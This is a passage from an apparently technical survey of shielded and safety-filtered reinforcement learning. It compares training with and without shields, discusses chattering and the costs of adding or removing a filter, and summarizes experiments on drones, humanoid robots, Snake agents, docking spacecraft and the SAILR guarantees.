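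The second network predicts the valid actions for this rule. Its only feedback after each step is whether the environment accepted the action the agent tried. Its early predictions were poor, but this did not harm learning. An advantage of adjusting values is that a wrong prediction doesn't permanently rule out a valid action.

In one example from the maze, the frontier loss had clearly separated valid from forbidden actions after 30,000 steps. With ordinary deep Q-learning, the two were still hard to tell apart after 100,000 updates. Seurin and colleagues call this example cherry-picked, but it is consistent with their method's higher success rate. They compared the method only with ordinary deep Q-learning, so it is unclear whether a penalty would have worked as well. A penalty of 0.1 would have widened a gap of 0.01 between a valid and a forbidden action to 0.11, about the same as their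 margin.

The frontier loss assumes that the best policy never proposes a forbidden action. This is reasonable when a rejection only wastes a step, but it can fail when a shield substitutes another action, for the same reason as with a penalty. If the agent can only dash or halt in B and a separate controller acts carefully after an override, proposing dash is worth 3. The frontier loss would push the value of proposing dash below 0, the value of halting, and the agent would no longer have a reason to walk.

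### Putting the correction in the policy update

A designer can also apply the correction to the policy, as the distance losses in the previous section do. Such a loss isn't part of the reward, so it doesn't directly lower the value of states where overrides happen. On the ledge, it could teach the agent to propose careful in B without making it leave at A.

*Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (2026) stores executed actions and trains the policy to imitate them. This avoids the problem of calculating a policy gradient for an action the policy didn't choose. The method gives more weight to actions that its critics rate as better than expected, and multiplies each weight by

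1 + 5 × (size of the correction ÷ largest possible action)

with the fraction capped at 1. If the shield made the largest possible correction, the record counts six times as much as one in which it changed nothing. Every record still contains a safe action, so the weights affect only which safe actions the policy learns to prefer.

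## Performance when the shield stays on at deployment

An agent that will be deployed with a shield can train with it, as in most of the experiments so far, or train without it and get the shield only at deployment. The shield blocks the same actions either way, but an agent that trained with it usually performs better.

Sometimes the designer has to add the shield after training. *Shielded AI for Hybrid Systems* (Brorholt, 2022) mentions policies that come from a third party and safety concerns that arise after an expensive training run. The hazard can also be new, such as an obstacle that wasn't there during training.

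### The cost of an override

An agent trained without a shield learns to act in an environment where every action it proposes takes effect. Adding a shield later can therefore reduce its return. For example, the return falls from 9 to 2.7 in the version of the ledge where dash earns 10.

For a policy that always picks the same action in a given state, this loss has an exact formula. Let V(s) be the value of state s under the policy without a shield. Let Q(s, b) be the value of executing b once and then following the policy, again without a shield. The return that the policy loses when the designer attaches the shield is

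E[ Σ γᵗ (V(sₜ) − Q(sₜ, bₜ)) ]

where the sum runs over the overrides in a shielded episode and bₜ is the substitute action. On the ledge there is one override, one step into the episode, and it costs 0.9 × (10 − 3) = 6.3, which is the difference between 9 and 2.7.

The loss therefore depends on how many overrides occur and how much each one reduces the expected return. The loss is especially large when an override leads to a state that the policy rarely encountered in training, because Q(s, b) is low if the policy acts badly from then on.

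### Chattering

A policy can also run into the same limit over and over. Suppose a robot moves along a track toward a target at position 12, and its policy always outputs a step that covers half the remaining distance. A shield replaces any step that would take the robot past position 10 with a step of 1 backward.

| Step | Position | Proposed move | Executed move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | +2 | +2 |
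| 2 | 10 | +1 | −1 |
| 3 | 9 | +1.5 | −1 |
| 4 | 8 | +2 | +2 |

Step 4 is the same as step 1, so the robot repeats this loop forever. Its average distance from the target is 3, although it could get within 2 by stopping at 10. An agent that trained behind the shield could learn to stop there.

Control engineers call this kind of oscillation chattering. *Multi-Step Model Predictive Safety Filters* (2023) warns that it can cause safety violations as well as poor performance. A filter's guarantee depends on a model of the system, and that model may be inaccurate when chattering changes the input rapidly.

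Projection would end the loop in this example, because the closest safe move at 10 is to stay put. The robot would stop there while the shield overrode every further proposal. But in systems with momentum and many joints, even a filter that makes small corrections can cause chattering.

### A humanoid robot with a late filter

In *Filter-Aware Fine-Tuning for Safe Humanoid Whole-Body Tracking*, Mohnot, Helten and colleagues (2026) studied humanoid robots that copy a reference motion, such as a human operator's. In one test, the reference motion reached into a space occupied by a ball. Whenever the filter held the hand back, the robot fell further behind the reference, so the policy moved the hand forward again. The robot oscillated violently and pushed the ball out of place.

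Corrections can also disturb parts of the body that the filter doesn't protect. In another scene, the filter kept the robot's torso away from an obstacle, and the robot bent sharply forward and raised a knee. Without the filter, it did neither. Before it had recovered, its hand approached a second obstacle and the filter intervened again. Two seconds later, the robot was more upright but still out of position.

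Training with the filter on doesn't necessarily solve these problems. If the policy's input doesn't include the obstacle, the policy can't distinguish an obstacle slightly to the left of the hand's path from one slightly to the right until the filter intervenes. Mohnot and colleagues therefore continue training a finished policy with the filter on and add information about the nearest constraint to its input: how close the constraint is, how fast the robot is approaching it, and which changes to the action would help. The policy also receives a short history of this information and of past corrections, and the reward penalizes both corrections and proposed actions that conflict with the filter.

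This method reduced time in violation by 91% for one base policy and 21% for another, compared with training with the filter alone. Some violations remained because the filter relies on an imperfect model and can relax its constraints when it can't satisfy them all. On a physical robot, the new policy completed all ten trials of the reaching task. An operator had to stop a comparison policy, which had continued training without these additions, in five of ten trials.

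### Five systems trained both ways

*Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues, 2023) directly compares training behind the shield, which it calls "pre-shielding", with adding the shield after training, which it calls "post-shielding". Confusingly, *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* uses the same terms for preemptive and post-posed shields.

The comparison covers five simulated systems:

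| System | What the agent controls | Safety rule | What it should minimize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random walk | Slow, cheap steps or fast, expensive ones | Cover a set distance in time | Cost of the steps |
| Bouncing ball | Whether to hit the ball, ten times a second | Keep the ball bouncing | Number of hits |
| Cruise control | Acceleration of a car behind another | Don't crash | Distance to the car in front |
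| Voltage converter | Storing or releasing energy | Stay within 0.5 volts of 15 volts | Voltage error and switching |
| Oil pump | Whether the pump is on | Keep the oil volume within limits | Oil volume |

Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues trained every agent ten times and tested it on 1,000 runs each time. The agents trained without a shield received a penalty of 0, 10, 100 or 1,000 for breaking the safety rule. Those with low penalties achieved the lowest costs of all when they were also tested without a shield, but they broke the safety rule. Higher penalties reduced the violations but did not eliminate them.

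When every agent was shielded at deployment, those that had trained with the shield performed better. Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues explain that the others may have learned an unsafe strategy that the shield then overrides. This can happen with the oil pump, which must stay off for two seconds after it is switched off. The shield must therefore block switching it off when the volume is already low, but an agent that minimizes the volume has a reason to keep it near the lower limit.

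The paper presents most of these costs as charts, but Brorholt's thesis gives figures for an earlier version of the bouncing ball. These are medians for a run of 120 seconds, after 12,000 training runs:

| Training | Hits, shield off | Times the ball stopped, shield off | Hits, shield on | Decisions overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behind the shield | – | – | 36.9 | – |
| No shield, penalty 10 | 0 | 5.06 | 69.2 | 5.8% |
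| No shield, penalty 100 | 40.5 | 0.054 | 66.8 | 4.1% |
| No shield, penalty 1,000 | 39.5 | 0.006 | 63.7 | 3.4% |

With a penalty of 10, the agent learned never to hit the ball, so the shield made every hit. The agent with a penalty of 1,000 was almost safe without the shield, since the ball stopped only about once in 170 runs. Yet the shield increased its hits from 39.5 to 63.7.

The agent makes 1,200 decisions per run, so an override rate of 3.4% means about 41 overrides, or nearly two thirds of all hits. The shield forces a hit whenever waiting might be unsafe under the worst possible bounce. Brorholt notes that these forced hits may come at poor points in the ball's path. Each override added about 0.6 hits on average. A shield can therefore interfere often even when the accident rate is low.

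Adding the shield late harmed performance less in the random walk, where it overrode roughly one of the about 8.6 steps in a run. The late shield always increased the cost, but the agents that had trained with a penalty of 10 still had lower costs than unshielded agents with penalties of 100 or 1,000. An override replaces a slow step with a fast one, which puts the agent ahead of schedule and may let it take a lower-cost step later.

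### Choosing among several safe replacements

With the ball and the random walk, the agent has only two actions, so the shield has no choice of substitute. In cruise control, several actions may be safe. Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues trained an agent without a shield for 12,000 episodes, with a penalty of 10, and used another 4,000 episodes to optimize the shield's choice:

| Choice of substitute | Cost | Overrides |
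|---|---|---|
| Random safe action | 11,371 | 13.50 |
| Chosen to minimize overrides | 11,791 | 11.43 |
| Chosen to minimize cost | 10,768 | 17.43 |
| Safe action the agent rates highest | 11,493 | 14.55 |
| Agent trained behind the shield | 6,912 | – |

The best rule reduced the cost by 5%, while training behind the shield reduced it by 39%. A better substitute helps little if the policy keeps steering the car into situations where the shield has to act.

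The rule with the fewest overrides had the highest cost, so the number of overrides is a poor measure of performance. Following the agent's own preference was no better than choosing at random, possibly because the agent's Q-values don't account for later interventions by the shield.

### ShieldNN and the curb

In another driving experiment, adding a filter late seemed to cost very little. Ferlez, Elnaggar and colleagues (2020), in *ShieldNN*, trained PPO agents to drive a simulated car along a curved road with stationary pedestrians on it. The filter, itself a neural network, corrects only the steering. After 6,000 training episodes, they tested each agent for 200 episodes with the filter off and on:

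| Training | Track completed, off | Track completed, on | Hit a pedestrian, off | Hit a pedestrian, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pedestrians, no filter | 8% | 99% | 99.5% | 0.5% |
| Pedestrians, no filter | 95% | 100% | 8.5% | 0% |
| Pedestrians and filter | 62% | 100% | 44% | 0% |

With the filter on, even the agent that had never encountered a pedestrian nearly always finished the track. Moving the pedestrians slightly made almost no difference. But on a new track, this agent couldn't complete the course even after 500 more episodes of training, while the other two agents completed 98% and 97% of the new track on average after the same retraining. Track completion doesn't measure how smoothly or how fast the car drove.

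During training, the agent with the filter collected 28% more reward than the one that faced pedestrians without it, because fewer of its episodes ended in a collision. But by the end of training, it hit the curb in 30% of episodes, compared with 8% for the agent without the filter. Ferlez and colleagues explain that the filter steers the car away from pedestrians and therefore toward the side of the road. Their safety rule covered only pedestrians, so the filter did nothing to keep the car from hitting the curb.

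### When adding the shield late costs little

The formula for the loss helps explain why the results differ so much. A car that swerves around a pedestrian soon returns to a stretch of road that its policy can handle, so an override causes little loss. In the bouncing-ball task, most of what matters happens when the shield intervenes. The guide robot seems to be more like the car, because policies trained without a shield did about as well under its strict shield as most policies trained with a weaker one.

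Penalizing unsafe behavior during training can also prepare a policy for a shield that is added only at deployment. In the ball task, though, even the highest penalty worked much less well than training with the shield.

Other recent studies support training with the filter, though not all of them compare this with adding it later. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025), an agent learned to plan the path of a drifting car. The filter made large corrections at first and smaller ones later, and the agent learned faster and earned more reward than one without a filter. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) found that training a drone with its filter improved performance and reduced chattering.

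### A different shield at deployment

An agent trained behind one shield can have similar problems when deployed with another. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) calls it critical to use the same filter in training and deployment, because the policy learns to avoid unnecessary overrides by that particular filter. The optimality theorem also requires the filter to stay the same.

A stricter shield can bring back chattering. Suppose the robot on the track trained with a limit of 10 and learned to approach it in steps of at most 2 and then stop. At deployment, the limit is 9. From 7, the robot moves to 9, where it proposes another step forward and the shield sends it back to 8. It then proposes to move to 10, and the shield sends it back to 7, where the cycle repeats. Its average distance from the target is 4, although it could stay within 3 by stopping at 9.

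Agents behind the adaptive shields described earlier could recover when the shield changed because they were still learning. A finished policy can't recover this way because it has stopped learning. A stricter shield at deployment can still be a sensible compromise if the agent can't learn behind it, as with the guide robot.

A looser shield has no effect on a policy that the training shield never had to override, since it also allows every action the policy proposes. If the limit on the track moves to 11, the robot still stops at 10, so it is as safe as before but doesn't use the extra space.

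Loosening the shield can be dangerous if the policy relied on overrides. On the original ledge, a policy that walks and proposes dash gets a return of 2.7 behind the shield it trained with. If the deployed shield lets one dash in ten through, the return falls to 0.9 × (0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 10) = 1.53, which is less than the return of 2 for leaving. Loosening a preemptive shield carries a similar risk, because the agent can then choose actions it has never tried.

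When the filter is learned, it is harder to know whether the shield used in training matches the one used at deployment. In *FAITH* (2026), the filter and the task policy both learn during training, so the deployed filter may differ from the one that shaped the policy's early experience. The paper proves an equivalence for a perfect filter but states that this is not a guarantee for the deployed controller, whose filter is approximate.

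## What happens when the shield is removed

A designer may want to train with a shield and deploy without one, because a shield uses computing time at every step and may need information that the deployed robot doesn't have. In *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, for example, a single filter for a team of 20 robots needs every robot's state and proposed action. It takes 16.9 milliseconds per step, about a third of the time available. The policy takes 0.6 milliseconds per robot.

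On the ledge, removal is costly if the policy depends on the shield. Suppose the policy walks to B and proposes dash half the time. Behind the shield it returns 2.7, but without the shield it returns

0.9 × (0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × (−10)) = −3.15

Even if the policy proposed dash much less often, it would earn more by leaving at A, unless the rate fell to about 6% or less.

The theorem of Oh and colleagues implies that this policy is as good as any safe policy as long as the same shield stays on, so the agent has not failed to learn.

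### Why the policy still proposes unsafe actions

One cause is that safe and unsafe proposals can earn the same reward behind the shield. If the algorithm credits proposals and there is no penalty, dash and careful are both worth 3, so how often the trained policy proposes dash depends on its starting point and on chance. With projection, a whole range of proposals can earn the same reward. If 0.4 is both the best and the highest safe steering command, every proposal from 0.4 to 1 earns the same reward behind the shield, but only 0.4 is safe without it.

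Masking has a different effect, because blocked actions get no training. On the original ledge, a preemptive shield leaves careful as the only action in B, so the agent takes it with probability 1 whatever its logits are, and neither logit gets a gradient. If both logits start at 0, they are still at 0 when the designer removes the mask. The agent then dashes half the time in B, and its return is −3.15.

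More training on the allowed actions helps only partly. Suppose B also contains the safe action crawl, and training raises the logit for careful to 2 and lowers the one for crawl to −2. With the mask, the policy picks careful 98% of the time. Without it, the policy picks dash 12% of the time because dash still has a logit of 0, and the return falls from 2.67 to 1.30. An agent that uses Q-values can do worse. If its initial estimate for dash is 5 and training never corrects it, the agent will dash every time.

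Masking by rescaling also changes what the agent's outputs mean. In the steering example, the agent learns to output 0.5 to produce a command of 0.2. If the designer removes the rescaling, the car steers at 0.5, which is outside the verified range.

Finally, the agent has no experience of states near failure. If a filter keeps a car a meter from every wall during training, the car never learns to steer away from a wall that is closer than that. This lack of experience doesn't cause the first unsafe action, but it makes the agent less likely to recover from it.

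### Losing reward and losing safety

After the shield is removed, a policy's return can fall without the policy having become unsafe, and it can rise even when the policy has. In each row below, the policy walks to B and proposes *careful* half the time and another action the other half. In the last row, a conservative shield also replaces *halt*, a safe action that earns nothing.

| Other action in B | Return, shield on | Return, shield off | Unsafe episodes, shield off |
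|---|---|---|---|
| Dash, which earns −10 | 2.7 | −3.15 | 50% |
| Dash, which earns 10 | 2.7 | 5.85 | 50% |
| Halt, which earns 0 | 2.7 | 1.35 | none |

The number of overrides gives an upper limit on the loss of safety. Imagine two copies of the same policy, one with a post-posed shield and one without, that start in the same state and face the same random events. They behave identically until the first override. If the shield never has to override the policy in an episode, the unshielded copy gets through that episode safely too. Therefore

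P(unsafe episode without the shield) ≤ P(at least one override with the shield)

This assumes that the shield never lets an unsafe action through. The probability is per episode, so a low override rate per step can be misleading. If the shield has an independent 1% chance of overriding each step, 92% of 250-step episodes contain at least one override. The limit can also be far too high, since a conservative shield overrides many harmless actions.

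### A drone with and without its filter

In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig tested removing the shield, a safety filter, from a simulated quadrotor. The drone had five seconds to fly a figure eight. At each of 250 steps it earned a reward of up to 1, depending on its distance from a moving reference point. The limits on its position were 5% tighter than the path, so a drone that followed the path perfectly would break them. The filter planned 20 steps ahead and made the smallest correction that kept the drone within its limits.

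They trained PPO with every combination of three changes:

- The filter corrects actions during training.
- The agent pays a penalty equal to a weight times the squared size of the correction.
- Episodes start only in states from which the filter can keep the drone safe, which they call a safe reset.

Each version was trained five times and tested from 100 starting points with the filter on. The penalty reduced violations in training, smoothed the drone's control inputs and raised its return. Safe resets also raised the return and sped up convergence. Filtering reduced training violations to nearly zero, especially when combined with safe resets. Standard PPO needed 2.5 times as many steps to pass a return of 200 as agents with filtering and safe resets. Combining all three changes led to the highest return and the fewest violations, but each training step took about five times as long.

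They then varied the size of the penalty and tested the agents with the filter off as well. The filtered agents in this comparison used all three changes. The others trained without any of them and paid a constant penalty for each violation. The table shows average returns and their standard deviations:

| Training | Penalty | Return, filter on | Return, filter off |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0 | 200.2 ± 17.1 | 222.1 ± 13.7 |
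| No filter | 0.01 | 208.3 ± 15.5 | 229.0 ± 10.1 |
| No filter | 0.1 | 210.3 ± 14.4 | 222.2 ± 10.9 |
| No filter | 1 | 199.1 ± 15.6 | 206.8 ± 14.6 |
| Filter | weight 0.1 | 212.6 ± 13.8 | 11.2 ± 15.7 |
| Filter | weight 1 | 214.1 ± 14.0 | 31.2 ± 44.8 |
| Filter | weight 10 | 210.7 ± 14.0 | 210.7 ± 50.0 |
| Filter | weight 100 | 202.4 ± 13.4 | 202.3 ± 19.1 |

The agent with a weight of 1 had the highest return with the filter on, and its return fell by 85% without the filter. For comparison, a drone that always stayed 28 centimeters from the reference point would earn 214, and one that always stayed a meter away would earn 34.

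With a weight of 10, the average return was the same in both tests, but the standard deviation rose from 14 to 50. Since no flight can earn more than 250, some of the unfiltered flights must have scored far below the average. A weight of 100 nearly eliminated this problem, but the return was about 12 points lower than with a weight of 1.

None of the agents in the table broke the limits with the filter on, but all of them did without it, including those that kept their return. Higher penalties led to fewer violations. The agents that had trained without a filter earned more when it was off, probably in part because the path itself leads outside the limits. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues advise against removing the filter even when the agent has trained with a penalty.

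Each agent also controlled a real Crazyflie, a small research drone, for five flights. Each flight was two laps of a figure eight in 15 seconds, with a maximum return of 375. The agents trained with the filter averaged between 305.5 and 316.1. An agent trained with neither a filter nor a penalty averaged 263.5, and one with a violation penalty of 1 averaged 311.7. All these flights used the filter, so the results support training with the filter when it will stay on, but they don't show how the drone would have flown without it.

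### Snake agents without their shield

In the drone experiment, a large enough penalty preserved the average return. Penalties worked less well in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, which used a two-player version of *Snake*. Each player steers a snake through a network of corridors to collect apples of its own color, and loses if the snake hits itself or the other snake. At each crossing, the shield estimates the risk of a collision in the next few steps.

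Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues trained four deep Q-learning agents for 270,000 steps each. One agent had no shield. Another had a strict shield, which blocked actions with a collision risk above 1%. The other two had informed shields, which also gave the agent a reward of −100 for each blocked action. One of these used the same 1% threshold, and the other used 50%.

All the shielded agents earned more reward than the unshielded one during training. But every 10,000 steps, the researchers had the agents play 1,000 games without a shield, and in these games the agent that had trained without one did best. This held both with a reward that favored collecting apples and with one that encouraged agents to take risks and cut off the other snake. With the apple-collecting reward, the agent trained with the strict informed shield had clearly fewer collisions than those trained with the other two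 shields, but more than the agent trained without a shield.

These are the final results for the risk-taking agents, over 1,000 games in each condition. All tests with a shield used the strict one.

| Training | Average reward, shield off | Wins, shield off | Average reward, shield on | Wins, shield on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 78.13 | 870 | 95.97 | 913 |
| Strict shield | 39.06 | 698 | 93.26 | 906 |
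| Strict informed shield | 60.28 | 776 | 97.50 | 919 |
| Permissive informed shield | 45.05 | 741 | 96.89 | 925 |

With the shield on, the agents won about equally often and never lost through a collision. Without it, the agent that had trained behind the plain strict shield won 172 fewer games than the one that had trained unshielded. Adding a penalty for blocked actions during training recovered 78 of those games (45%). The table gives no variation between training runs, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

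Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues think the timing of the penalty may explain why the informed agents still did worse. An unshielded agent gets its negative reward when it crashes, but an informed shield penalizes an action that could lead to a crash several moves later, so the agent may find it harder to learn what the danger is. The penalty is also the same whether an action has a 2% or a 100% chance of ending in a crash, whereas the drone's penalty depended on how far its proposed action was from a safe one.

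Collisions end the game in *Snake*, so reward and safety fall together when the shield is off. Measuring the two effects separately requires a task in which an agent can break the safety rule and still succeed.

### Spacecraft that dock too fast

Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) used such a task in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* ("run time assurance" is another name for a post-posed shield). They trained 880 agents with PPO and soft actor-critic, using ten random seeds per configuration, and tested each finished policy 100 times with the shield on and 100 times with it off.

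In the main task, a spacecraft starts 100 to 150 meters from another and has to come within 20 meters at less than 0.2 meters per second. The safety rule is a speed limit that drops as the spacecraft approaches. Breaking the limit doesn't end the episode, so an agent can exceed it most of the way and still dock.

They compared four filters. Two replace an unsafe action with that of a backup controller, and two use projection. In each pair, one filter checks actions against a precomputed safe set and the other simulates what the backup controller could still do. The table shows PPO agents in the two-dimensional version of the task:

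| Filter in training | Override penalty | Docked, filter on | Docked, filter off | Steps over the limit, filter off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement, precomputed | no | 85% | 83% | 155 |
| Replacement, precomputed | yes | 88% | 89% | 1 |
| Replacement, simulated | no | 92% | 34% | 148 |
| Replacement, simulated | yes | 73% | 46% | 148 |
| Projection, precomputed | no | 96% | 23% | 127 |
| Projection, precomputed | yes | 93% | 80% | 153 |
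| Projection, simulated | no | 96% | 19% | 115 |
| Projection, simulated | yes | 95% | 77% | 156 |

The agents in the top row docked almost as often without the filter, but they broke the speed limit on 155 of about 230 steps. Judged by docking alone, they would seem not to depend on the filter. Most of the penalized agents that trained with projection also still docked but drove too fast for much of the way.

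Agents trained with the filter but no penalty seem to have learned nothing about the speed limit. Agents trained with neither a filter nor a penalty broke it about as often, on 126 to 144 steps. Agents trained with a penalty but no filter broke it on only about one step. Their docking rates ranged from 68% to 93% across the four sets of experiments, so differences of that size in the table may not come from the filter.

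The penalty for each override was 0.001, compared with a reward of 1 for docking, so an agent could trigger the filter 200 times and lose only 0.2. Hamilton and colleagues left the effect of larger penalties to future work. In the three-dimensional version, though, the same small penalty worked well with three of the four filters. Agents trained with those three docked 89% to 93% of the time without the filter and broke the limit on one to six steps.

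The remaining filter, projection with a simulated backup, was so restrictive that it overrode the agent's action at every step. Agents trained without the filter but with a penalty for speeding docked 80% of the time when tested without it and 3% of the time when tested with it. Agents trained with the filter never docked after it was removed, probably because they had hardly ever docked in training.

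The docking results also confirm that override counts are a poor guide to how much an agent depends on the filter. In two dimensions, agents trained with the speeding penalty but no filter broke the speed limit on about one step when tested without a filter. When the precomputed projection filter was turned on, it still overrode them about 135 times per episode. It overrode penalized agents that had trained behind it about 199 times, which isn't so different, but those agents broke the limit on 153 steps when it was off.

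A second task, balancing a pendulum, shows how much the choice of learning tuple can matter. Most PPO agents learned to keep the pendulum upright without triggering the filter, and removing it made no difference to them. But when PPO stored the executed action, the filter intervened about 28 times per episode. Without the filter, the pendulum left its allowed range after 65 of 200 steps on average. Soft actor-critic had no such problem when it stored executed actions, which is expected because it is off-policy and the gradient bias affects on-policy algorithms.

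Hamilton and colleagues conclude that agents "sometimes" become dependent on the filter. Among agents with the same configuration but different random seeds, some became dependent and others did not, which fits the idea that an indifferent policy drifts by chance. They found dependence more often with PPO than with soft actor-critic, but the comparison is weak for docking. The soft actor-critic agents rarely docked even with the filter on, so their docking rate had little room to fall. Most soft actor-critic agents trained with a filter also exceeded the speed limit on hundreds of steps once the filter was off.

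### Removing the mask from a strategy game

The experiment of Huang and Ontañón involves only a loss of reward. In μRTS, an invalid action, such as giving an order to an empty cell, wastes a turn but does no damage. They trained PPO with full masking and then tested it without the mask, again averaging over four runs:

| Map | Return, mask on | Return, mask off | Orders to invalid cells, mask off |
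|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 | 40.0 | 33.5 | 64 |
| 10×10 | 40.0 | 25.9 | 129 |
| 16×16 | 40.0 | 17.3 | 165 |
| 24×24 | 40.0 | 17.4 | 150 |

The last column is an average per game, and a game lasts at most 200 steps, so the agents wasted most of their turns on the two largest maps. They still earned over 40% of their original return on those maps.

Untrained logits could explain why removing the mask does more harm on larger maps. Suppose training raises the logit of the right cell to 5 and leaves every other cell at 0. Without the mask, the agent picks the right cell 91% of the time on the smallest map (16 cells) but 21% of the time on the largest (576 cells). A real network shares features between cells, so its logits for masked cells won't all stay at 0, but the number of possible mistakes still grows with the map.

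Huang and Ontañón also trained agents without a mask, using penalties of up to 1 for invalid actions. On the three larger maps, these agents rarely found a reward and never averaged a return above 1, far below the agents whose mask was removed after training. On the smallest map, however, an agent trained with a penalty of 0.01 reached the maximum return of 40, compared with 33.5 for the agent whose mask was removed. If a task is too hard to learn without a mask, a policy that depends on its mask can therefore still do better after losing it than a policy trained without one.

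### Results from 2025 and 2026

Newer experiments have found the same dependence. In *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, robots had to reach their goals without hitting obstacles or one another. Robots trained using soft actor-critic with a filter that corrected every unsafe action had collisions in 98% of episodes once the filter was removed. The paper attributes this to action aliasing, which let the critic overrate unsafe proposed actions, and to the lack of near-collision states in the training data. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* also warns that a policy may come to rely on a filter used in training.

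Some robots also work without the filter they trained with. In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) trained a humanoid robot that avoided obstacles and climbed stairs with its filter off. Training combined the filter with a reward that favored proposals that didn't need correction. *HULK* (2026) uses the same method for a humanoid that has to exert force with its whole body. The paper cautions that the deployed policy lacks the mathematical safety guarantee of an ideal filter, because the training filter was only approximate and the robot runs without it.

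## Training a policy to do without the shield

A policy depends on its shield because training gave it no reason, or no data, to avoid the actions the shield blocks. Several training methods try to supply one or the other before the shield comes off. They differ in what happens when the agent proposes dash in B:

| Method | What happens | What the algorithm learns from |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual removal | The shield blocks the dash, but less and less often | The real result of dashing, −10 |
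| Ending the episode | A backup policy takes over | Dash, followed by a penalty and no further reward |
| Absorbing the correction | The shield substitutes careful | Careful, as the action to propose next time |
| Curriculum of interventions | A teacher moves the agent to a safe state | No reward, and one rescue fewer |

### Switching the shield off gradually

Carr and colleagues give two reasons for switching off a shield once the agent has learned the task. The shield may be stricter than necessary, for instance when a failure would be unfortunate but not dangerous. A trained network is also easier to analyze formally if the analysis doesn't have to include the shield.

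In their 2022 experiments, they trained REINFORCE agents behind a mask for 1,000 episodes and then removed it in one of two ways. Some agents lost the mask all at once. For others, the mask applied with a probability p that fell from 1 to 0, so the agent could sometimes take an unsafe action and learn from the result. Training continued until episode 5,000. The table shows how many episodes broke the safety rule, averaged over six tasks:

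| Shield | Violations during training | Violations after training |
|---|---|---|
| Never on | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Always on | 0 | 0 |
| Switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Switched off gradually | 27 | 5 |

After the sudden switch, the agents broke the rule in nearly half of the remaining 4,000 training episodes. They still earned more reward than agents that had never had a shield, which Carr and colleagues attribute to their earlier experience of the rare rewards. Agents whose shield was removed gradually earned as much reward as agents that kept it.

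The count of 27 depends partly on how quickly p falls, because the shield still blocks most unsafe actions while p is high. The fact that there were only five violations after training is better evidence that the agents had learned to avoid those actions themselves. The paper's abstract describes the agents as remaining safe, which is slightly too strong. There is also no guarantee for other tasks.

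The ledge suggests one reason why the gradual method might work better. Suppose the agent dashes half the time in B whenever the mask is off. If the mask disappears at once, walking is suddenly worth −3.15, so the agent has a reason to leave at A before it has learned to be careful in B. With p at 0.9, it dashes on only 5% of its visits, and walking is worth

0.9 × (0.95 × 3 + 0.05 × (−10)) = 2.12

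This is still more than the 2 for leaving, so the agent keeps walking to B and can learn to stop dashing there. As it learns, p can fall further. The agent still needs as many dashes to learn this, since it learns nothing about dashing while the mask is on, but the dashes are spread out, so they don't drive it away from B.

Those dashes are real failures, so gradual removal gives up the shield's main benefit during training. The agents in the switch-off comparison also kept their state estimator, which lists the states they might be in. The estimator relies on a partial model of the environment, so the agents still needed a model after the shield was removed.

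### Treating an override as the end of the episode

*Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (Wagener, Boots and Cheng, 2021) introduces SAILR, a method that protects the agent throughout training and changes what it learns from an override. When the agent proposes an action that is too risky, a backup policy takes control. SAILR then gives the learning algorithm a modified record of the episode, in which the proposed action earned −1 and led to a state where nothing more happens and every reward is zero. An ordinary algorithm such as PPO can learn from these records.

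On the ledge, dash is then worth −1 and careful is worth 3. With an ordinary override penalty of 1, dash would be worth 2, because the agent would still collect the reward for careful. SAILR removes all the reward that would have followed the override, so the incentive to avoid overrides grows with the reward still to come.

The trigger compares the agent's proposal with what the backup policy would do. Let F(s, a) be the estimated probability of failure if the agent executes a in state s and the backup policy acts from then on, with later failures discounted. SAILR intervenes if

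F(s, a) − F(s, backup) > η

where η is a threshold chosen by the designer. The left side is an advantage, measured in risk instead of reward.

Suppose η is 2%. If the backup policy has a 30% chance of failure and the proposed action has a 31% chance, SAILR allows the proposal, because intervening would hardly help. A shield with a fixed limit of 5% would block it. But if the backup policy is perfectly safe and the proposal has a 4% chance of failure, SAILR intervenes and the fixed-limit shield doesn't.

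### What SAILR guarantees without the backup policy

Wagener and colleagues prove two bounds for the learned policy after the intervention mechanism is gone. They assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that an unsafe state earns nothing, and that the agent can't leave an unsafe state. Suppose the learned policy is within ε of the best return in the modified process. Its discounted probability of failure is then at most

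F(start, backup) + (η + σ)/(1 − γ) + ε

where σ allows for errors in the risk estimate. Its return is lower than that of any comparison policy by at most

2P/(1 − γ) + ε

where P is the discounted probability that the comparison policy would trigger an intervention.

The safety bound depends on the agent always having an action that the shield allows. In any state, the action with the lowest estimated risk is no riskier than the backup policy, so it never triggers an intervention. A policy can therefore replace each blocked action with an allowed one. In the modified process, this avoids a reward of −1 and can only add rewards of zero or more. A policy that often triggers interventions therefore falls far short of the best return, and a policy whose return is within ε of the best triggers them with a discounted probability of at most ε.

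The policy behaves the same with and without the mechanism until the mechanism first triggers, so removing it adds at most ε to the risk. With the mechanism on, each step adds at most η to the backup policy's risk, apart from estimation errors, and these additions sum to at most η/(1 − γ).

The performance bound follows from how much a trigger can reduce the comparison policy's return in the modified process. That policy loses at most the penalty of 1 plus the rest of its return, which can't exceed 1/(1 − γ). The learned policy does at least as well as the comparison policy in the modified process, to within ε, and its return can't fall when the mechanism is removed.

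These guarantees are weaker than they may look, because ε is an amount of return in one place and a probability in another. With γ at 0.99, the highest possible return is 100. If a policy falls short of the best return by 1, which is only 1% of that maximum, the bound allows a failure probability of 100%.

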